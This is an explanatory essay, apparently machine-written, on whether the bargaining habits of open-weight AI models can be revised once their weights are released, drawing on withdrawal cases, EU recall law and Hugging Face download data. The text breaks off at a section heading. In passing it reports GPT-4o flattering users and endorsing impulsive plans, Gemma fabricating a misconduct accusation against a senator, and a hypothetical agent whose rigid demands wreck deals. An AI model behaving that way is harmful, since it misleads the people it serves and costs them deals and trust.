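# Open-weight models as bargaining dispositions that cannot be recalled

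## Released weights, copies and the dispute over revising AI bargaining behaviour

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. People keep copies on their own machines, shrink them to fit cheaper hardware, retrain them for particular jobs and pass them on. The developer that trained and released the original cannot correct those copies. This matters to a dispute about AI systems that negotiate for people and companies. If such a system bargains badly, for example by making demands so rigid that deals collapse, one answer is that the fault is temporary because developers retrain and replace their models all the time, though copies of open-weight models may be an exception.

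A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's objective. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains that training determines the model's behaviour by setting its weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because open source traditionally means that code, data and methods are public as well. Anyone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot repeat its training.

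### From Meta's release to a private computer

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on 23 July 2024. On the model's Hugging Face page, *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta reports that training took 1.46 million graphics-processor hours and calls the result a "static model". The files do not learn from use. Meta planned to release improvements in future versions, as separate files. Nearly anyone who leaves contact details and accepts the licence can download the model with one command, and may then copy, modify and redistribute it. They own any modifications they make.

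Some of those who download the model republish it unchanged. Positron AI's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* is a byte-for-byte copy of the version that Meta tuned for conversation, with a cryptographic fingerprint for each weight file so that others can check the match. Positron AI keeps this copy as the fixed source for its own compressed versions. The copy would stay the same if Meta altered its own files.

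Most people who want to run a model at home need a smaller file, which they get by quantization, or storing the weights with fewer bits. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) made thirteen quantized copies of the conversational Llama model with llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary processors. The original uses 16 bits for each weight and takes up 14.96 GiB. The simplest 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block one scale, *s*. It replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *q* between −8 and 7 for which *s* × *q* is closest to *w*. With a scale of 0.02, for instance, a weight of 0.053 is stored as *q* = 3 and read back as 0.06. Kurt's 4-bit copies were 68 to 71 per cent smaller than the original, or roughly 4.3 to 4.8 GiB, and each took a single command to make. On a server's main processors, they also produced text faster, at 4.4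 to 6.8 tokens (word fragments) a second against the original's 2.8. For Apple computers, basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* is a ready-made 4-bit file of similar size.

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, unlike quantization, which is meant to save space while preserving it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards, and Meta used it to make the conversational version. Outsiders can do it on a far smaller budget. Unsloth's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* links to a free online notebook in which the user adds a dataset, clicks "Run All" and gets a modified model to export or upload. A wholesaler could fine-tune a model on records of its past negotiations to make it haggle more like the wholesaler's own buyers.

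A derivative is a model made from another model's weights, for example by fine-tuning or quantizing them, merging them with a related model's or attaching an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights). Hugging Face counts 2,831 models as "Finetuned" from the conversational Llama, according to the listing on basecompute's page. The label is loose, since the count includes basecompute's own build, which is only quantized.

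A hosted model, by contrast, stays on a server run by the developer or another company, and users reach it there. When the company replaces the weights or edits the model's standing instructions, every user's next message goes to the revised system without any action on their part. Time (2026) reported that the character of consumer-facing assistants changes with each new release, citing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described as less emotive and less positive than its other recent models. A company can also host an open-weight model, and its users then get whatever revisions that company chooses to make. But the operator, meaning whoever runs a particular copy, decides on its instructions, tools and replacement. An operator running Llama on an office computer gets a newer model only by installing one.

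### What it means for a model to have a bargaining disposition

This section uses "bargaining" as DiGiovanni does in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits, algorithmic trading and diplomacy. The parties make demands and offers, and each has an outside option, which is what it will do if the talks fail. They either reach compatible demands and divide the resource, or commit to incompatible ones and take their outside options.

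A bargaining disposition is what a model tends to demand, concede, threaten and accept when interests conflict. Suppose two firms can save $100,000 by pooling an order, and each sends an AI purchasing agent to negotiate how to split the saving. The first firm's agent always holds out for 60%. The order goes ahead if the other agent accepts $40,000. But if the other agent insists on an even split, their demands total $110,000, so there is no pooled order and neither firm saves anything. Two copies of the first agent would also fail to agree, since together they would demand $120,000.

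The word "regular" is in that definition because one hard bargain could come from chance or an odd turn in the conversation. An agent has the disposition only if it holds out across many deals, with different counterparts and wordings. The disposition can benefit the agent's owner. If every counterpart would accept an even split and a share *p* would also settle for 40%, holding out for 60% earns 0.6*p* of the gain on average, while proposing an even split earns a certain 0.5. Holding out therefore earns more whenever *p* is above five sixths, and a firm that owns such an agent may not want it revised.

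The example doesn't specify whether training put the 60% rule in the weights or the operator wrote it into the agent's instructions. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions. They locate an AI's character in both its weights and its scaffolding, which is the code and instructions around the model. Under that definition, two firms could run identical weights and still deploy agents with different characters.

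### The dispute over revision

One side of the dispute holds that the bargaining behaviour of early models matters little because it will not last. Developers themselves treat their current standards as provisional. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two examples: OpenAI writes its model spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to apply "0-3 months ahead of the present", and Anthropic expects important changes to its equivalent for Claude. According to the essay, developers can probably retrain an easily noticed, well-scoped behaviour fairly easily by creating training data that counters it. A rule like "never take less than 60%" is very well-scoped. Models may also have little settled disposition to preserve, since they have rarely dealt with outside parties so far. Forethought gives the example of a Claude model running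 a vending machine, which might offer a polite customer an excessively generous deal or might drive an extremely hard bargain.

Competition could also displace models that bargain badly. MacAskill and Davidson, who think AI character matters a great deal, concede that commercial and military pressure will narrow the range of characters that companies build, and that human instructions will limit how those characters show in practice. An owner would have an obvious reason to replace an agent that keeps losing profitable deals.

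Critics of this view have mostly argued that later models will inherit the behaviour of earlier ones. Forethought gives several reasons: developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, they are reluctant to reopen a behavioural standard that took long internal negotiation, their customers build software around the old behaviour, and the public comes to expect it. MacAskill and Davidson also argue for path dependence, because the first AI systems people meet will shape what they expect of AI, and companies will build to those expectations. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni is concerned that early AIs, or the people directing them, might hastily make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.

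The argument from released weights does not depend on later models inheriting the habits of earlier ones. Even if the developer notices the 60% habit, trains it away and releases a successor that bargains impeccably, the files that other people already have stay the same. Retraining changes only the developer's own copy, and a new release only gives operators something better to switch to. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer cannot rescind access to weights that others have downloaded, as NTIA points out, and removing them from a platform such as Hugging Face does not stop people from sharing them by other means.

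Optimists reply, reasonably, that a developer does not need to recall old copies if their operators voluntarily stop using them, and most software users do upgrade eventually. The same access that puts a copy beyond the developer's control also lets its operator retrain it at will.

### Five links

The claim that AI bargaining behaviour can *always* be revised by retraining or replacing models is literally false once a single copy with such behaviour is beyond the reach of anyone willing to revise it, but few people would care about one copy. The claim worth contesting is the practical one that early bargaining behaviour matters little because later revisions will replace it. The argument from released weights defeats that claim only if five conditions all hold.

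1. **Copies cannot be recalled.** Recall here means removing or correcting copies already in other people's hands, which is more than ending further distribution. (Regulators use the word in a legal sense as well.) This link fails if developers, platforms or courts can in fact get the copies deleted or changed.
2. **Copies stay in use.** Operators have to go on running legacy copies, those still at work after the developer has stopped supporting the model. If they all move to newer models within a year or two, the link fails, however many old files survive.
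3. **Bargaining behaviour belongs to the weights.** If the 60% demand came from the operator's instructions, the old weights are not to blame for it. The operator could remove the demand by editing a line of text, or could carry it over to the newest model by pasting the same line in.
4. **It survives modification.** Many copies in circulation are derivatives. Rounding every weight to four bits might blur a disposition, and fine-tuning on a firm's own records might overwrite it. The old model would then live on while its way of bargaining did not.
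5. **Legacy copies meet other agents often enough to matter.** A copy that summarises documents on an office computer never bargains with anyone. Even one that does bargain may turn up too rarely for its counterparts to lose much by it or to adapt to it.

Any one of the five links can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. A laboratory test might show that fine-tuning leaves a model's demands intact, but not whether any firm still runs that model. If each link had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a one-in-three chance (0.8 to the fifth power). These odds are only illustrative, and most of the links are matters of degree: some copies stay in use, some of their behaviour comes from the weights, and some of that behaviour survives.

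The first link and the second are the easiest to confuse. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that people can keep copies and run them indefinitely, but this doesn't mean that anyone will. Keeping the model runnable takes only a stored copy and a program that still reads the format. Keeping it in use also requires an operator who continues to pay for hardware and electricity, maintains the surrounding software, and still prefers the model to newer ones, some of which are also free to download. The stubborn purchasing agent costs other firms money only while somebody keeps using it to negotiate.

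## Attempts to withdraw models after release

Government bodies treat the release of weights as irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, writes that a system released this way "cannot be rolled back". NTIA makes the slightly weaker claim that it is difficult to "un-release" weights once they are widely available. Both bodies base this on how copying works, not on counts of surviving copies. Companies have still tried to withdraw models after outsiders had obtained them, and three cases from 2023 to 2025 show how far those attempts succeeded. None of the cases involved bargaining, but they also apply to a stubborn negotiating model, because a model's behaviour doesn't affect how easily its file can be copied.

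### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta released its first four LLaMA models, which had between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It offered them only to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. Everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so the file stays available as long as enough of them keep sharing.

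Users soon put copies on ordinary websites as well, and Meta targeted these with takedown requests alleging copyright infringement. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero posted one such request against a web application on the platform and asked Meta and the page's owner to respond publicly. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights. Vice also found that one repository named in a request had already gone offline.

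GitHub disabled a network of 403 repositories after Meta (2023) sent it a notice on 20 March. The network consisted of a parent repository and all its forks, which are linked copies that users make under their own accounts. GitHub disabled the whole network because it had more than a hundred members and Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed to the same extent.

Meta did not get the model back. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) quotes a June letter in which two US senators told Meta that the full model had appeared online within days, "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes the same letter as saying that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". The senators were arguing a case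 against Meta, and "always" is a prediction, but GitHub could delete only the copies it hosted, and no company could delete the torrent. Meta had also tried the usual alternative to full release, sharing the weights only with vetted people, but the restriction lasted a week.

### WizardLM-2, 2024

In April 2024 WizardLM, a team of Microsoft researchers, announced three open models under the name WizardLM-2. The largest, 8x22B, was a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Microsoft deleted the release from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a statement of 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised and explained that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or offensive output that Microsoft required before any release. The team said it was out of practice because it had released nothing for months.

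By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". OctoAI, a company that ran open models on its own servers for customers, had also started offering the largest version at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI planned to keep swapping in whichever variant was best, so it listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and Microsoft would have missed this copy if it had searched by name.

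The case is a good test of whether a fast withdrawal can keep a model from spreading. Microsoft withdrew the model about as fast as a company can, before most potential users had heard of it, but people had already copied it.

### Gemma, 2025

Google's Gemma is a family of small open-weight models. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma had invented a detailed story of misconduct when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. It had also supplied links to nonexistent news articles, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*. Google responded on 31 October by removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. It said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it "never intended this to be a consumer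 tool", as quoted by VentureBeat. Android Authority reported that developers could still use the model through a programming interface.

Google closed one hosted route to the model but took no action on the weights. Blackburn raised this objection in a second letter, published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). She wrote that developers had "already exported and deployed the same underlying model weights" in hundreds of applications, and that closing AI Studio did nothing to stop them. She also put the number of people who had downloaded Gemma at more than 200 million, but the number of downloads can differ from the number of people. In May 2026 Google still listed the Gemma family on its Hugging Face page, although the listing does not establish whether the version she complained about was among the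 files.

Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not fabricate an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google could have prevented the fault. One query is weak evidence for that, but if she is right, Google was running a better-behaved model while the old weights continued to circulate. Under the argument from released weights, the same would happen with bargaining.

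### A hosted model for comparison

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more easily in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

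Sycophancy is a better analogue for a bargaining disposition than a missed test or an invented crime, because it is a tendency that runs through many conversations. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of ChatGPT within about four days of its full rollout, and no user could have kept that version running. The rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and it wouldn't have undone any contracts the model had negotiated during those four days.

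### Which copies each lever can reach

Developers of open-weight models have four main levers after release, and each reaches a different set of copies.

Deleting the repository stops new downloads from that address. It can also disrupt some existing users, because a lot of software fetches a model by name the first time it runs on a machine. A firm's program may therefore fail to start on a server set up after the deletion. But these tools normally save the files locally, so machines that already have them keep working. Mirrors such as Positron AI's copy of Llama 3.1 also stay online.

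Licence terms can in principle require a user to delete a copy on a private machine. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), Meta may end the agreement with a user who breaches it, and that user must then delete the model and stop using it. But Meta first has to find the user and establish a breach, and it cannot use this clause against an operator whose copy bargains obnoxiously while complying with the terms. Enforcement is also weak where a breach would be flagrant. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. People who got the original LLaMA from BitTorrent had never accepted a licence.

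Some developers have since given up most of this control. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Meta released its 2026 open model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence instead of the "janky Llama licenses of old". Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence to anyone who keeps to its terms, which mostly concern notices and attribution. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, was released under the similarly permissive MIT License. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* describes that licence as having no usage caps and no registration requirement. The developer of such a model has no list of users to contact and no obvious grounds for telling them to stop using it.

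A model's owner can send takedown notices to have copies removed from other people's websites. US copyright law protects hosting companies from liability for what their users upload, provided that they remove infringing material promptly when the owner notifies them. The user who posted the material can contest the notice, and the host may then restore the material unless the owner sues. GitHub publishes a guide to the process for both sides. Notices work well against public copies on cooperative platforms, as the 403 repositories show, but not against copies shared over BitTorrent or kept on private disks. The owner also has to find the copies and allege infringement. Notices are therefore of little use against people whose licence lets them copy the model, and lawyers dispute whether copyright covers numbers produced by a training program.

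Copies of withdrawn models may become easier to find. The UK AI Security Institute discusses techniques for tracing a model's ancestry and watermarking its weights, which might identify a renamed copy like OctoAI's. People can evade these techniques with some effort, but the institute thinks they could still be useful, as fingerprints are. It sees getting distribution platforms to adopt them as the main obstacle.

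NTIA also says that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where the developer can send a legal demand to a company. There may be no such company when a model is small enough to run on a laptop. The copies most exposed to legal pressure may therefore be the ones handling the most negotiations, which somewhat supports the optimists.

The fourth lever is a corrected version, which can reach anyone who wants it. If the developer puts the new files at the old address, new users and programs that fetch the latest files get the correction automatically. However, Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a repository, and careful engineers often tie a program to one of them so that it doesn't change unexpectedly. Those programs don't get the correction until an engineer chooses to update them.

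### The European Union's power to order a recall

Governments can also restrict models, but the effect depends on what they restrict. South Korea temporarily removed DeepSeek's chatbot from app stores over claims that the Chinese company had sent user data to China without consent. The removal applied to an app that connects to a hosted service, so it could not affect anyone running DeepSeek's open weights on their own computer.

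The EU's AI Act goes further and covers the models themselves. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission may also request that the provider comply with its ordinary duties, or that it take measures to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk. Its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. A provider that fails to comply with a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

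The Act's definitions partly explain what a provider would have to do about copies that other people have downloaded, although they concern AI *systems* (products built around a model) and it isn't certain how they apply to bare weights. Withdrawal means a measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means a measure aiming to get a system back from those who deploy it, take it out of service or disable its use. Because both definitions refer to a measure's aim, a natural reading is that a provider could comply by making a serious attempt, even if it failed. The provider would delete its repositories, send notices to platforms with mirrors, write to the customers it knows about, end licences where it can, and publish a warning with a corrected model. These are the same measures as before, but now the provider could be fined for not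 taking them. The Commission might demand more, but it can't make a provider delete files that the provider can't reach.

An authority can also act against a company that uses the model instead of the developer. The Act separately empowers national authorities to make companies correct, withdraw or recall AI systems that present a risk. A German wholesaler with a purchasing agent built on old weights, for example, is easy to find and has reason to comply. This route could work well against large, visible operators in Europe but would do little about anyone else. The authority would also have to treat rigid bargaining as a risk covered by the Act, which is mainly concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a string of failed purchase orders does not fit easily into those categories.

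Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor once a model is released, and directs developers of open-weight models towards safeguards and documentation before release.

### Stopping distribution may still reduce future use

The UK AI Security Institute says that release cannot be rolled back, but that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread and a safer replacement can make the old one obsolete sooner. Most people who want a model get it from its main download page. Torrents and anonymous mirrors are harder to find, and a business may reasonably distrust files from a stranger. In comments that NTIA quotes, GitHub similarly argued that even for content posted publicly, "the default state is obscurity", and that wide availability depends on platforms that help people find it.

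How much withdrawal achieves depends heavily on timing. If *f* is the share of a model's eventual operators who already have a copy when the developer withdraws it, and *m* is the share of the rest who would find one elsewhere, then the share that ends up with the model is *f* + (1 − *f*)*m*. Suppose *m* is 30 per cent. If the developer acts within hours and *f* is 5 per cent, about a third of the eventual operators get the model. If it acts after a year or two and *f* is 80 per cent, 86 per cent get it. These shares are invented, and publicity about the withdrawal could push *m* up, but with most other values early withdrawal would still keep the model from more people than late withdrawal.

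Developers are likely to notice problems with bargaining behaviour late. Microsoft noticed its mistake within hours because toxicity testing was an item on a checklist. A habit of holding out for 60 per cent shows up only over many deals, and the developer of an open-weight model doesn't see those deals. A developer that hosts its model can see much more. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes Anthropic's discovery that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system Claude runs on. Even a developer that heard about the bargaining habit might not act on it, because overly tough bargaining is embarrassing but much less scandalous than the problem that made Google close a website, and some customers may like it.

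A developer has full control of an open-weight model only before release. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing, which included fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after the release, other people produced hundreds of versions with the safety training removed. A developer worried about how its model bargains could test it in a few thousand negotiations before release and retrain it if the results were bad, but this would fix only the habits that the tests caught.

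## What download records show about old models

The second link in the argument is that old copies stay in use, which is hard to observe because operators run them on their own machines. The obvious substitute is the download count that Hugging Face keeps for each model, though it is a rough guide to how many people obtained a model and a worse guide to how many still run it. By download count, old models remain very popular. In May 2026 the most downloaded language model of its size was still the conversational version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released almost two years earlier.

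### What Hugging Face counts

A model's page usually holds several files. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the platform counts only requests for particular "query files", so that one download isn't counted several times. The default is config.json, a short file that describes the model's structure. For GGUF, the single-file format that llama.cpp reads, every file counts, so a person who copies a whole page of quantized versions adds one download for each.

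Hugging Face's download count includes HEAD requests, which retrieve a file's details without its contents. Programs send them to check that a saved copy is up to date. A server that restarts every night and checks its saved model each time could add 365 downloads a year without fetching the weights again. Those requests would be decent evidence that somebody still runs the model, but the public total doesn't separate them from other requests. Hugging Face also warns that its figures "are not deduplicated by user".

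Much of the traffic comes from automated tests. Software teams often have a server rebuild and test a program whenever somebody changes the code, and a test may load a small model just to check that loading works. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. Its tests automatically download OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses.

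Other practices lower the count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a large deployment can appear as a single download if the company saves the model on its own servers and reuses that copy. Cloud companies may also keep their own copies for customers, and some users get models from other platforms, such as ModelScope.

Download counts don't measure how often a model is used to negotiate. If a software team's tests request a model's configuration file 50 times a day, they add 18,250 downloads a year, even though the model never negotiates with anyone. A wholesaler could download the same model once, use it to negotiate 10,000 purchases, and add only one download to the count.

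### Totals that favour older models

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out embedding models and image generators, so their data are more relevant to bargaining than figures for all of Hugging Face. Up to July 2025, they use monthly download records that Hugging Face gave them for the leading developers. Since then, their own program has recorded every public model's download total each day.

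A snapshot from 23 May 2026 lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes. The table below shows five of the ten listed in the class with seven to nine billion parameters. The last column gives each model's total downloads divided by the number of months since its release.

| Model | Released | Downloads by 23 May 2026 | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
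| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 63 million | 4.9 million |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | December 2023 | 58.7 million | 2.0 million |
| Llama-2-7b-hf | July 2023 | 31.2 million | 0.9 million |

The totals are cumulative, so an old model keeps its place on the list even if people have stopped downloading it. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has gained downloads more than twice as fast as Mistral's model, but its total is only slightly higher because Mistral's model came out more than a year earlier. The monthly averages are also weak evidence of current downloads. Llama 2's 31.2 million downloads could have come at a steady 900,000 a month, or nearly all in its first year.

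In the largest size class, over 250 billion parameters, newer models have displaced older ones more quickly. Qwen3.5-397B made the top ten within about three months of its release in February 2026. But it needed only 3.8 million downloads, while tenth place among models with seven to nine billion parameters took 30.2 million.

Totals also vary widely with the counting method. Lambert and Brand count 942 million Qwen downloads up to March 2026. *State of Open Models in 2026*, from theCUBE Research, gives about two billion for the first seven months of 2026 alone, and Alibaba claimed more than three billion in six months, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Some of the gap presumably comes from models that Lambert and Brand exclude. In the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple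 public models*, users discuss all-time totals for individual models that fell from one day to the next, perhaps because of a correction.

### Whether downloads fall as models age

Monthly downloads sorted by release date would be far more useful than lifetime totals. Lambert and Brand publish monthly figures mainly by developer, but Meta's figures come close to showing downloads of older models because Meta released few open language models after Llama 4 in April 2025. Total downloads of the Llama family rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million by March 2026, or about 25 million a month. Nearly all of these added downloads were of models at least five months old, and many were of much older models.

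Before September 2025 the Llama family had averaged roughly 15 million downloads a month, so downloads seem to have sped up as the models aged. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because Lambert and Brand removed anomalous spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data. By August 2025 Llama had dropped out of the ten open models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. Both trends could be real if people had stopped using Llama through OpenRouter while test servers and private operators kept requesting the files.

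Lambert and Brand also compare models at the same age. Their relative adoption metric divides a model's downloads *t* days after release by the tenth-highest total in its size class at the same age. A score of 1 means that the model is level with the tenth-placed model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 at 180 days. The download totals behind these scores show how differently models age:

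- gpt-oss-120b had 2.7 million downloads in its first 30 days, then 3.8 million in each of the next two 30-day periods. Over the following 90 days it averaged 3.7 million per 30 days.
- MiniMax M2.1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had 246,000 in its first 30 days, 77,000 in the next 30 and 49,000 in the 30 after that.

Both series cover less than a year, too short a period to show what happens after a developer stops supporting a model. They do show that downloads don't always fade within weeks.

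Engagement with open models does usually seem to fade. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) cites research by Choksi and colleagues in which engagement peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But this average may not describe the few popular models that would supply most legacy copies. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

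Longpre and colleagues are much more sceptical that downloads of old models reflect meaningful use. They used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted each user at most once a day for a given model, but models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate share of downloads. They attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading the models without any meaningful use. They therefore limit their main analysis to downloads within a year of a model's creation, arguing that a better or more efficient version is usually available well before then.

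If they are right, most downloads of old models are noise and the second link looks weak. But their filter rests on this assumption and can't test it. The one case they document, OPT-125M, is much too small to be a useful negotiator. Llama 3.1 8B is a common choice for real work and is also convenient for tests, and the records don't show how its downloads divide between the two. A one-year cutoff would also remove from the data any purchasing agent still running two years after its model's release.

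### The 2026 download ranking

Hugging Face's download ranking for 2026 appears to favour old models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), which covers activity from January to August. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. theCUBE Research describes the ranking as one of downloads during 2026, so downloads accumulated in earlier years would not explain the result.

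Most of these downloads probably have nothing to do with bargaining. The only model on the list that either summary names is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, ten times the lifetime total of the conversational Llama 3.1 8B. It is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find texts with similar meanings. It doesn't write anything, so it cannot make or refuse an offer. Companies also have a good reason to keep an old embedding model, because numbers from different models are not comparable and switching means processing the whole document collection again. They wouldn't have this reason to keep an old negotiator.

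Neither summary gives the number of embedding models among the other 24, but broader figures suggest that text generators are a minority. Longpre and colleagues had annotators classify the 2,875 models that had appeared in a weekly top 200. In 2025, text generators received 20 per cent of this group's downloads, while models that embed or classify text received 23 per cent and image generators 23 per cent. Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads on the platform, according to The AI Wire, whereas the smallest Llama 3.1 model has eight billion.

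The 2022 date is also doubtful. Longpre and colleagues note that Hugging Face did not record when models were created before 2022, although people had shared models such as BERT and GPT-2 there since 2019. If the summer report relies on the same date field, "2022" may well mean "2022 or earlier", and some of the thirteen models could be even older than they appear.

### New derivatives

Derivatives are in one respect better evidence than downloads, because making one requires choosing a parent model and usually training something. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag that the uploader uses to name the parent. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads, as well as copies converted for local use, such as GGUF files. Their figures therefore mostly cover fine-tuned models and adapters.

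By this measure, developers change their preferred starting point quickly. In December 2023, 57 per cent of new derivatives were derived from Mistral's models. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, just after the release of Llama 3.1, and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Among models less than a year old, those from Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025.

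This supports the optimists' view, since a firm that starts building a purchasing agent today will probably not base it on Llama. But the shares cover only new derivatives. A firm that fine-tuned Llama in August 2024 and has used the result ever since would appear only in that month's figure, and later figures would not show whether it had switched. An 11 per cent share of a growing total can also be a large number. Constellation Research cites a count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives from Hugging Face's summer report, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama.

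The shares are also for whole model families. A derivative made in February 2026 from Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, counts towards Qwen's rise as much as one made from Qwen3.5, released that month. The rise could therefore look like a switch to newer models even while a habit in an older Qwen model was spreading into new derivatives.

Longpre and colleagues estimate that 7 per cent of downloads go to models two or more derivations away from the original, such as a quantized copy of a fine-tuned model. The estimate comes from the same 2,875 popular models of all types, so the share for language models alone could be quite different. It also leaves out less popular models, where long chains of derivation may be more common. The estimate does not measure whether a way of bargaining would survive two rounds of modification.

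Third parties make most of the copies that people run at home. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. When Alibaba releases a corrected model, the other conversions stay unchanged unless their makers convert the new one too.

### What remains unknown about use

The download records show that old language models remain easy to get. In early 2026, Llama files at least ten months old still received millions of requests a month. They were available at their original address, in formats that current software reads. Anyone who wanted to use a two-year-old model as a negotiator could have had it running the same day.

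Download records don't establish how many such negotiators exist. The number of copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could be higher or lower than its 152.4 million downloads, because one download can supply a thousand machines and one machine can account for thousands of downloads. The count also doesn't go down when an operator deletes a model or switches to a newer one, so it doesn't show whether a firm that downloaded Llama in 2024 still uses it.

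A developer could learn somewhat more than the public can. Organisations that pay for Hugging Face's top plan can get anonymised logs of individual requests for the models they publish, along with counts of unique downloaders. Meta could probably use those logs to distinguish between a thousand firms that each request a file once and a test server that requests it every hour. But it couldn't tell which of those firms used the model to negotiate, and it would get no further records from a copy on a machine that never contacts Hugging Face again.

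## What server scans and hosted traffic show about current use

Server scans and hosted traffic come closer than download counts to showing what people run. Security researchers scan the internet for private servers that list their installed models to anyone who asks, and companies that host models measure how much text those models process. The two sources give different results for old models. Models labelled "llama" were the most common kind on exposed private servers throughout 2025, while Meta's share of open-model traffic on the hosted service OpenRouter fell from more than a third to zero.

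### Private servers that anyone can reach

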